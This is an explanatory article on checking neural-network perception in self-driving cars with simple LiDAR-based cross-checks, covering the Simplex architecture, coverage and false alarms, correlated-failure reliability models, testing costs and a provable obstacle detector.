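# Checking learned perception with simple independent measurements, and how much this catches

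## What a simple cross-check is and how its coverage is counted

Learned perception is software, usually a deep neural network, trained on many examples to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Self-driving cars, drones and experimental landing systems for aircraft use it. A simple cross-check safeguards this software with a second, separately built routine that measures one easy part of the same scene. When the two results conflict, the vehicle treats the network's output as possibly wrong.

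On a city street, a car's perception network must find everything ahead, name each thing (pedestrian, van, bicycle) and track it over time. A much simpler routine runs beside the network and uses LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and derives distances from their reflections. The routine outputs only that something solid is 20 metres ahead. If the network's list of objects has nothing at that spot, one of the two is wrong, which is a reason to brake. The network is the main channel, the LiDAR routine is the check channel, and determining whether anything solid lies ahead is the sub-task.

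A rotating LiDAR spins a vertical stack of lasers, and each turn yields a grid of distances. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one unit on Waymo's robotaxis that has 64 lasers, a reading every 0.136 degrees and a range of 75 metres. A check can work with very few of these distances. The design in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reduces the scan to three, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. It uses no camera images in its safety functions, because LiDAR measures distances directly and engineers can process them without any learned component.

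### Why the network cannot check itself

Object-detecting networks attach a confidence score to each detection. A low score could be used as a warning, but an object that the network misses may have no score at all. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this approach on CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in LiDAR scans. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 contained at least one road user in the corridor ahead for which CenterPoint had no matching detection. The researchers ranked the frames by their highest confidence score, treating lower scores as more suspicious. They then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. The result was 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains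 some object with a high score. Using only the top score is crude, and a subtler method might do better, but it would still have no score to use where the network proposed no object.

Scores also mislead when an input is nothing like the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as a digit with a probability of 0.95 or more.

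Laboratory tests can compare a perception system's output with labels that people have added to the images, but a moving car has no such labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that a conventional run-time monitor can often read the state of the system it checks, and that this reading is the ground truth. A perception monitor has no equivalent reading, because the existence of the object is itself in doubt. Every method of catching perception errors on the road is therefore indirect.

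### Two uses of an easy measurement

A sub-task of perception may matter for safety by itself. A car that has missed a solid object in its path is in danger whatever else the network got right. *Perception Simplex* works out how little a check for such objects has to measure. To avoid a collision, a car must stay out of the space that obstacles occupy, so the check needs to find the combined occupied space but doesn't need to identify the obstacles or separate one from the next. It needs height only to tell whether an object, such as a road sign, hangs clear above the car's roof. It can ignore objects wholly hidden behind a wall, since a car that avoids the wall avoids them too. The check must still measure distance. Placing an obstacle too near makes the car drive worse, but placing it too far away can cause a crash, so the designers need a firm bound only on overestimates.

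Whenever either channel delivers new data, the software checks whether the network's detections cover each obstacle in the LiDAR output. For each uncovered obstacle, it computes whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. If they could, it brakes the car.

Cheng and colleagues sort wrong outputs into missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong sizes. The braking rule can catch missed objects, and it can catch wrong sizes when the network's box leaves too much of the obstacle uncovered. It cannot catch wrong classes or ghost objects. Ghosts escape the check because it starts from the obstacles that the LiDAR routine found, yet braking hard for a ghost in dense traffic is also dangerous.

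An easy measurement can be useful even when nobody needs its answer, because the main channel's failure on the easy part is a sign that the channel has become unreliable in general. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor of this type for a network that labels every pixel of an image as road, building, person and so on. The monitor compares the geometry of the labelled image with LiDAR points and estimates the network's current accuracy from how well they fit. Unlike a check for missed obstacles, this inference relies on the empirical assumption that whatever spoils the easy part (glare, a dirty lens, an unfamiliar street) tends to spoil the hard part too.

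Neither use lets us infer success on the hard task from success on the easy one. A network has to register that something is there to find and name a pedestrian, so if it fails the easy task, it has also failed the hard one. But a network that classes a child on a scooter as a traffic cone, at the correct distance of 20 metres, still passes the existence test. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser cannot tell the two apart, and stopping for everything would make the car close to useless. They conclude that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor purely semantic tasks such as classification.

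### Other ways to monitor a network

Comparison with another sensor is one of several indirect methods of checking a network's outputs. Some monitors use domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion, to rule out impossible outputs. Others compare outputs over time and raise an alarm when, for example, an object flickers in and out between video frames. Many others inspect the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute for patterns that did not occur in training.

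In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by the threat they address. One group tests whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) its makers designed it for. Another detects inputs unlike the training data. A third looks for signs that the network has made an error. The researchers built a simple monitor of each kind for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 test images, the network was wrong in about 20% of cases. Together, the three monitors caught roughly half of those errors. They also needlessly rejected 39% of the images the network had got right, or 31% of all images.

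Inspecting the perception model's internals did little better on the road data in *TRIM*. Yatbaz and colleagues' best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one. On their test set, that is about 3,900 false alarms and 870 correct ones.

These monitors depend on the network they check. If the network misses the same parked truck in every frame, its output is perfectly consistent over time, so a consistency check won't catch the error. A monitor that works on hidden layers uses the same sensor and learned features as the output it checks. A separate sensor with a separate algorithm removes some of that dependence, but fog or an unusual object can still defeat both channels together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Changing only the sensor is not enough, because a system that uses LiDAR data can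 also be learned, as CenterPoint is.

A cross-check also differs from sensor fusion, although both use the same hardware. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) treats diverse redundancy, fusion and run-time monitoring as separate tools. Fusion merges several sources into one estimate, for instance by weighting each according to its past errors, and this averaging may hide disagreements between them. A cross-check uses the redundant sources for monitoring, with disagreement between them as the signal.

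### Origin in the Simplex architecture

Long before they had neural networks to check, engineers were building small components, simple enough to trust, that could overrule larger ones. These checkers have been called safety bags, safety kernels and emergency layers. Today's perception checks descend from the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* opened by questioning the common belief that diverse software is robust. According to Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), Sha proposed a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to gain the first's features while keeping the second's safety.

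Sha's example, in the position paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, is a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and a short verified program then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast routine overruns its time limit, the slow routine sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast routine is.

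Control systems are harder to check, because often no program can determine whether a steering command is right. Simplex uses a weaker test. It checks whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it stable. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has its own elaborate flight controller and a backup based on the decades-old control laws of the Boeing 747. The elaborate controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the backup can handle.

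Whether a list is in order is easy to test completely, and a flight controller's monitor can take the aircraft's measured state as given. Perception has neither advantage, because no quick test can fully check a description of a street, and the state is what the network has to estimate. *Perception Simplex* therefore applies Sha's pattern only to whether an obstacle exists. Its check channel uses a classical LiDAR algorithm for which its designers could derive a detectability model, a formula stating which obstacles the sensor and algorithm must detect and at what distance. The follow-up, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the earlier design did not cover classification and could respond only by ordering a full stop, which made the car overcautious.

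### Coverage, scope and false alarms

The merit of a cross-check comes down to a conditional probability. Coverage is the probability that the check raises an alarm in time, given that the main channel is dangerously wrong. It has two factors. Scope is the share of the main channel's dangerous errors that the sub-task could reveal at all. The in-scope detection rate is the probability of a timely alarm when the error lies within that share. Leaving aside alarms that happen to coincide with an error outside the scope,

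coverage = scope × in-scope detection rate.

An alarm counts towards coverage here only if it comes in time for the car to stop before the obstacle. In the earlier example, the obstacle is 20 metres ahead. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the deceleration in the simulations of *Perception Simplex*, it needs 15 metres to stop. That leaves 5 metres, which the car covers in a third of a second. A typical LiDAR makes ten scans a second, so the check has three scans in which to raise the alarm. An alarm on the fifth scan may make the crash less severe, but it does not count.

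Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's main channel is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car must perceive correctly to stay safe. Suppose also that an existence check could reveal half of those errors and catches 99% of that half. Its coverage is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. In a million demands, the main channel makes 100 dangerous errors on average, of which the check catches 49.5 and misses 50.5. If all these errors are equally harmful and every timely alarm prevents the harm, the check only about halves the risk. Someone who mistook the 99% for the coverage would expect one error to get through instead of about 50.

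| Scope | In-scope detection rate | Coverage | Dangerous errors that get through, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| no check | no check | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 19 |

In this example, perfecting the LiDAR routine would catch half an additional error per million demands, while widening the scope to 0.9 would catch more than thirty, even with a less reliable detector. A passed check in the original example proves little, since it lowers the probability of a dangerous error only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19,800.

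Coverage is informative only alongside the rate of false alarms, which are alarms the check raises when the main channel was right or its error was harmless. The collision test in *Perception Simplex* is meant to prevent alarms over harmless errors. Any monitor can reach full coverage by rejecting everything, and one of the runway monitors, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, nearly did. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to the images, it caught every error the network made but rejected 99.8% of the images.

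Because dangerous errors are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If the check in the example gives a false alarm once in 1,000 demands, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and 49.5 correct ones per million demands, so about 95% of its emergency stops are needless. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may itself be unsafe on a motorway.

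Of the two factors, scope depends on which errors the main channel makes, so engineers can estimate it only by collecting dangerous errors and sorting them by kind. The in-scope detection rate is harder to measure than it looks because it is conditional on the main channel having failed. A LiDAR routine that finds 99% of obstacles in ordinary traffic may find far fewer of the ones the network misses, if small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard for both. Error correlation measures how far two channels fail on the same inputs, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation. A safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, therefore needs the detection rate on the network's failures, which are rare in test records.

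## What probability theory says about two channels failing together

If the main channel and the check channel each fail on 1 demand in 10,000, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 100 million. On that reckoning, a car maker could combine two fairly good channels and get a nearly flawless system. The multiplication is a shortcut, though. The exact rule is

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(check fails, given that main has failed).

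The shortcut replaces the last factor with the check's failure rate over all demands. That is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that a failure of the main channel does not change the probability that the check fails. Separate teams, code and sensors do not guarantee this. Littlewood (1996) recalls in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that builders of fault-tolerant software once said independent development would produce independent versions, which would then fail independently. The probability models that corrected this mistake described programs written by people, but the mathematics applies equally to trained networks and sensors.

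### Demands that are hard for both channels

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced the first of these models for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might have written for the task. Each demand x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program drawn this way fails on it. For a neural network, the draw would include the choice of training images and the random numbers that training starts from.

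Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the derivation. Suppose two teams that never communicate each produce a program. On a particular demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x), whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which demand will come next. Averaging over all the demands that occur in operation gives

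P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over demands, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between demands. E[θ] is p, the failure probability of a single program, so the first term is the p² of the product rule. The product rule leaves out the variance, which is zero if every demand is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even two programs developed completely separately fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

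Dividing by p gives the probability that the second program fails when the first has failed, which is p + Var(θ)/p. The first failure is evidence that the demand was hard, and the second program is also more likely to fail on hard demands.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task that has five possible demands. One of them makes up 99% of all occurrences, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare and have difficulties of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. An average program fails on 0.58% of occurrences. The product rule predicts that two programs would both fail on 0.0034%, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other also fails with a probability of 0.64. Adding the second program therefore still removes about a third of the failures.

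Rare bad conditions can have the same effect on perception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 demand in 1,000 occurs in dense fog, that each channel misses one obstacle in ten in fog and none otherwise, and that only the weather links their failures. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 10,000 overall. Both fail together on 1 demand in 100,000, which is a thousand times as often as the product rule predicts.

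Real projects may not meet even this model's assumptions. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, observe that most models of this kind make very restrictive assumptions and fit versions developed in strict isolation from each other. If engineers used LiDAR scans to help label the training images for a camera network, for example, the labels could omit objects that LiDAR tends to miss. The network might then learn to ignore those objects, giving the two channels a shared weakness in addition to the shared difficulty.

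### Channels that find different demands hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the result to channels developed by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative and the two methods fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

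Littlewood and colleagues suspect that negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, since they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. The possible gain is also tiny. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, negative covariance can at best reduce joint failures from 1 in 100 million, the rate under independence, to none. Positive covariance can raise them to 1 in 10,000, at which point the second channel is useless. Designers can realistically hope only to shrink a positive covariance. The model is more encouraging about this because, other things being equal, the worst case is the one that Eckhardt and Lee described, where exactly the same demands are hard for both methods.

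Littlewood extended the argument to physical components, building on a model by Hughes in which operating environments differ in how stressful they are. His example is an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, one environment in ten stops every pump of that type, and the second pump adds no protection. Pairing two different types of pump replaces the variance in failure probability across environments with the covariance between the two types, which is usually smaller.

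The same reasoning favours a check channel built on different physics. A camera relies on light from the scene, so darkness and a low sun are hard for it. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less. A second camera with a second network would share most of the first one's hard demands, while a LiDAR routine would share fewer. Using a classical algorithm also helps, because a network may fail on an object unlike anything in its training data, and a routine with no training data cannot fail in that way. The covariance is still unlikely to be zero, because dense fog scatters the light that both sensors need, and both get little data from a half-hidden child.

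Littlewood and colleagues also warn that, while using sensors that work on different physical principles is a good way to reduce correlation among their physical failures, the argument does not extend to design faults in the processing. Two teams working with different sensors can still make the same wrong assumption about, for example, how far a load may overhang the back of a lorry. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask for positive evidence before anyone claims a low correlation.

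The reliability of each channel matters as well as their diversity. In the fog example, two channels with the same weakness failed together on 1 demand in 100,000. Suppose we replace the second with a crude device that misses one obstacle in five at random, in any weather. It shares no weakness with the main channel, yet the pair now fails on 2 demands in 100,000.

### The correlation formula

The models above average over all the channels that engineers might have built, and a particular pair can be better or worse than the average. For two given channels, we can record each failure as a 1 and each success as a 0, and then calculate the error correlation ρ between the two records. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, use this to work out what redundancy is worth. If both channels have the same small failure probability p, then

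P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

With p = 0.0001, the formula gives the following results.

| Error correlation ρ | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 100 million | 5,000-fold |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1 million | about 100-fold |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10-fold |
| 0.6 | about 6 in 100,000 | less than 2-fold |
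| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

A correlation of 0.01 removes 99% of the expected benefit here, though most fields would consider it negligible. To keep most of that benefit, ρ must be no larger than about p. Gottschalk and colleagues say that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and the most diverse pairs of image classifiers in their experiments had correlations of around 0.6.

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that one channel fails when the other has failed, which is about ρ + p. For two equally reliable channels, ρ is therefore almost equal to the share of main-channel failures that the check misses. In the fog example, this share is one in ten, and ρ is about 0.1.

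### Why correlation misleads for unequal channels

The correlation ρ is hard to interpret when a simple check fails far more often than the network it checks. Suppose the main channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the check on 1 in 10. In a million demands, the main channel fails 100 times and the check 100,000 times. Suppose also that the check fails every time the main channel does, so it catches none of the main channel's failures. The correlation is still only 0.03, because ρ measures how well the two failure records match overall, and the main channel works on 99,900 of the demands where the check fails.

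At a value of 0.03, the two channels of this unequal pair are far from independent. A value of 0.01 is also easy to misread. It meant a hundredfold improvement for the equal pair in the table, but here the check still misses 40% of the main channel's failures, so the improvement is only 2.5-fold.

The conditional miss probability avoids this trap. If m is the probability that the check misses an error, given that the main channel has made one, then

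P(both fail) = P(main fails) × m.

This holds for any pair of failure rates. In the unequal example, m is 0.1 if the failures are independent, 0.4 if ρ is 0.01, and 1 if the check catches none of the errors. m equals one minus the coverage when calculated over all dangerous errors, or one minus the in-scope detection rate when calculated only over errors within the scope.

Engineers who work with pumps and valves have long used a similar quantity, the β-factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood cites data from the early 1980s with values between 0.07 and 0.4. He also doubts that the β-factor stays constant. Making each channel more reliable may mainly remove faults that affect only one channel, so that common causes account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

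### A main channel and its checker

Many reliability models assume two channels that do the same job, but a cross-check pairs two unequal ones. Popov and Strigini (2010) modelled such pairs, which they call a primary and a checker, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. They note that engineers tend to regard checkers as obviously good practice, while duplicate versions of a program have been controversial for decades. Their analysis shows that the reliability of a checked system is just as hard to assess as that of a system with duplicate versions.

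The model separates complete checkers, specified to detect every error, from partial ones, whose specification lets some errors pass. The paper's example is a program that calculates the sine of an angle, with a checker that tests, among other things, whether the result exceeds 1. If the right answer is 0.9 and the program returns 0.3, that test will miss the error, however well programmers implemented it. An existence check on a perception network is also partial, and the gaps in its specification limit its scope.

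Let Q(x) be the probability of meeting demand x, θ(x) the probability that the main channel fails on it, and C(x) the probability that the check catches such a failure. The probability of an undetected failure is then the sum, over all demands, of

Q(x) × θ(x) × (1 − C(x)).

The check's coverage across clear weather, rain and fog is the average of its performance in each condition, weighted by the number of main-channel failures in that condition. Popov and Strigini show that weighting by how common each condition is does not give the coverage.

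An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 99% of demands occur in clear weather, where the network fails once in 100,000 demands and the check catches 99% of those failures. The other 1% occur in fog, where the network fails once in 100 demands and the check catches half of those failures. Averaging coverage over all demands gives 98.5%. But in a million demands, the network fails about 10 times in clear weather and 100 times in fog. The check catches roughly 60 of these 110 failures, so the true coverage is 54%. If the network instead failed mostly at night and the LiDAR check worked best at night, averaging over demands would understate coverage.

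Coverage therefore depends on the main channel as well as the checker. Popov and Strigini point out that we cannot define it without naming a main channel, or a population of main channels, whose errors the checker must catch. The same LiDAR routine could have high coverage beside a network that overlooks large trucks and low coverage beside one that overlooks thin poles.

Improving the network can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose that a network makes 100 dangerous errors per million demands and the check catches 50 of them. After retraining, the network avoids 45 of the errors that the check used to catch, but makes 5 new ones that the check misses. The network's errors fall from 100 to 60 per million demands, but the number that the check misses rises from 50 to 55.

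Retraining does produce new errors of this sort. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports on retraining a network that sorts computer-network sessions into clean ones and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously got right. According to the researchers, the same effect could harm a vehicle that measures distance with both a camera network and LiDAR. If the camera network had been compensating for some class of LiDAR failure and lost that ability in retraining, both channels would now fail in those cases. The researchers did not study whether this happens in practice, but nothing they observed ruled it out.

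Popov and Strigini's model also casts doubt on the common practice of testing a checker by injecting artificial faults and counting how many it catches. They accept this method for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam of the same radiation produces more faults of the same kind. But nothing guarantees that injected design faults resemble real ones. For example, testing a LiDAR check by deleting random objects from a network's output mostly removes cars and pedestrians in plain view, while the objects the network misses by itself may be hard for LiDAR to detect too. If the mix of faults changes, the fraction caught could in principle be anything from 0 to 1.

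### A check channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is legitimate in one situation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A beside a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, by which they mean that it will never fail critically, however long it operates. The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that the code was free of faults. Such a claim was at least conceivable for the backup, which was hard-wired and much simpler.

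The argument uses two quantities. The first, pA, is the probability that A fails on a random demand. The second, pB, is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. This is different from B's failure rate. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so B must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
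3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about how it was built, the same on every demand. Knowing it tells us nothing about whether A fails on this particular one.
5. The two events are therefore independent once pA and pB are known, and the probability of system failure is at most pA × pB.

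The variation in difficulty that invalidated the earlier product has no effect here. A failure of A may suggest that the demand is hard, but a perfect channel handles hard demands too, and step 2 already assumes that an imperfect channel always fails.

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and arrive at a bound of

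C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are now the assessor's estimates. With values that they consider plausible and cautious, 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, and no improvement to either channel would reduce it.

They also report a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which does not assume that the assessor's beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that pB is too, can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand ...*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference. Dependence between an assessor's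 beliefs remains a difficulty in that approach too.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to a simple monitor that watches a complex channel, as in a cross-check. The extended bound needs an extra term for mechanisms that the two share, such as sensors. False alarms need a separate bound because the monitor alone causes them. Where a false alarm is dangerous, they suggest that the probability of the monitor being imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as 1 in a million. This requirement can be relaxed if testing shows that false alarms are rare.

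The code of an obstacle check on a car could perhaps meet the standard of possible perfection, because a short routine that turns distances into a map of occupied space can be verified by mathematical proof. But such a proof takes the distances as given, and the code does not control whether a laser pulse returns from a wet black car. Littlewood and Rushby describe this difficulty for monitors in general. A monitor measures only a stand-in for the event of interest, and how well the two match varies from one demand to the next. They conclude that this match can be more or less reliable but never perfect, so the argument for the product bound does not apply to it.

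One example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

A designer can make the claim of perfection easier to support by restricting it to a stated class of obstacles within a stated range, but the product bound then covers only those obstacles. The problem is not limited to LiDAR. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favors using simple guards to reduce the trust placed in learned components, but concedes that it is difficult to build guards that perceive their surroundings without learned components of their own.

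### The cost of showing independence

Testing might demonstrate a low correlation even if theory cannot guarantee one. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this would take, starting with the amount needed to test a whole perception system directly. German roads had about four deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. At one camera frame per 10 metres, that distance corresponds to 25 billion frames.

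Driving that far once without a death proves little, because it could be luck. To show with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below p, testers need about 3/p trials in which it never occurs, which triples the number of frames. The researchers also require the automated car to be ten times safer than a human driver, and they allot at most half of the remaining risk to perception. In their most favourable case, the total is 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes of minimum-wage work per frame, labelling would cost more than 1.1 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

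Two independent channels would greatly reduce the testing needed. If the system may fail with probability q, each channel may fail with probability up to the square root of q, and testers can check the channels separately. The requirement falls to 52.2 million frames. If the channels' failures have a correlation of 0.01, however, it rises to 36.9 billion, even assuming that the correlation is known.

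Testers can use the smaller number of frames only if they show that ρ is no larger than about the square root of q, and showing this removes the saving. The statistical uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of frames. Even if the true correlation is zero, making the uncertainty small enough takes a few times 1/q frames, essentially the same number as testing the whole system directly. This is because the product rule is a claim about how often both channels fail together, and testers cannot establish how rare joint failures are from a test too short to contain any.

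Weaker claims need much less testing. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, so that testers need around 300,000 demands to collect 30 failures. If the check catches all 30, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten. If the check again catches every failure, showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred takes 300 failures and 3 million demands. Showing that it misses only one in 10,000, as independence would imply for an equally reliable check, takes 30,000 failures and 300 million demands. Testers can therefore realistically demonstrate a tenfold or perhaps a hundredfold improvement, provided that the test demands are representative of real driving and that they can reliably recognise the main channel's failures.

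The evidence can also go out of date when the network changes. For conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues describe the cautious policy of treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. Under the same policy for a cross-check, engineers would restart the count whenever they retrain the network, because the new version may fail in ways that the check has not been shown to catch.

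## What can be proved about a simple obstacle detector

No obstacle detector is perfect on every road, so Littlewood and Rushby's product bound does not apply to a LiDAR check as a whole. Engineers can still prove that a detector never misses an obstacle of a given size within a given distance while stated conditions hold. Bansal and colleagues designed Perception Simplex around a proof of this kind. How much such a proof adds to coverage depends on how often the conditions hold when the main channel has missed an obstacle.

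### Reducing the task

The check channel needs no object classes or exact heights, so for each obstacle Perception Simplex keeps only a distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The line touches the obstacle at its nearest point to the sensor and is tangent there to a circle centered on the sensor. The software redraws the line with every scan because the nearest point changes as the car moves.

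Measured distances always contain some error. An obstacle that seems too near only makes the car more cautious, so the designers limit the errors that make it seem too far away. In their evaluation on recordings from Waymo's cars, a detection was allowed to place an obstacle too far away by at most 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance, or 1.1 metres at 20 metres. The detection also had to cover at least 75% of the line.

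### Telling obstacles from the road

The check channel uses depth clustering, a published algorithm with no learned parts. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, so it records a column of points in each direction. The lowest laser hits the road close to the car, and the higher ones hit the road farther away or objects on it.

Depth clustering moves up the column and computes the slope of the line between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is close to 0°, and on the back of a van it is close to 90°. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the road. When the slope changes by more than 10°, a threshold set by the designers, it labels the upper point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

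Since this is plain geometry, it is possible to work out which obstacles the algorithm must find. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, did so before building the result into Perception Simplex. If the sensor is at height H and a laser points downwards at an angle ξ, then at a horizontal distance D its beam is at height

h(D) = H − D × tan ξ.

Consider an upright obstacle at distance D. Let beam r be the lowest beam that is still above the road at that distance, so that beam r − 1 has already hit the road in front of the obstacle. For a flat road and exact measurements, the theorem states that the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of two conditions is true:

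1. The obstacle is tall enough for both beam r and beam r + 1 to hit it.
2. Only beam r hits it, and the slope from the last road point to the point on the obstacle is greater than the threshold.

In the proof for two beams, the slope is 0° on the road, rises to some angle α between the last road point and the first obstacle point, and then becomes 90° because one obstacle point is directly above the other. The two changes, α and 90° − α, add up to 90°, so at least one of them must be 45° or more. The algorithm's threshold is always below 45°, so that change exceeds it.

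Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor is 2 metres above the road, three neighbouring lasers point 6°, 5.5° and 5° downwards, and a box stands 20 metres away. The first beam hits the road at 19 metres. At 20 metres, the second beam is 7 cm above the road and the third is 25 cm above it. If the box is 20 cm high, only the second beam hits it. The slope from the first beam's point to the second's is 4.4°, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. If the box is 30 cm high, both beams hit it, so the algorithm must detect it. A slope threshold of 4° would detect the smaller box too, but the algorithm might then mistake a ramp for an obstacle.

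Bansal and colleagues extend the theorem to obstacles that lean, obstacles raised off the ground, roads that change slope and sensors with a small, known range error, though a leaning surface must still be steeper than the threshold. With the lasers on Waymo's car, the smallest obstacle height the algorithm is certain to detect stays below half a metre out to the sensor's full 75-metre range.

That height jumps up and down with distance, because the beams are separate. For practical use, the researchers draw a straight line that never falls below the jagged curve. The resulting detectability model guarantees detection of any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

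y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The line is cautious, so the algorithm also finds many obstacles below it.

### When the car brakes

Perception Simplex brakes for a missed obstacle only if the car could hit it before stopping. The software uses the obstacle's measured position and speed, and an assumed maximum acceleration, to compute the region where the obstacle could be, which grows with time. It brakes if the car's planned path enters this region within the time the car needs to stop.

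The designers give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If the network misses it, the check channel brakes. As soon as the network detects the deer, the check channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the check channel cannot assess this. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about obstacles the network has detected.

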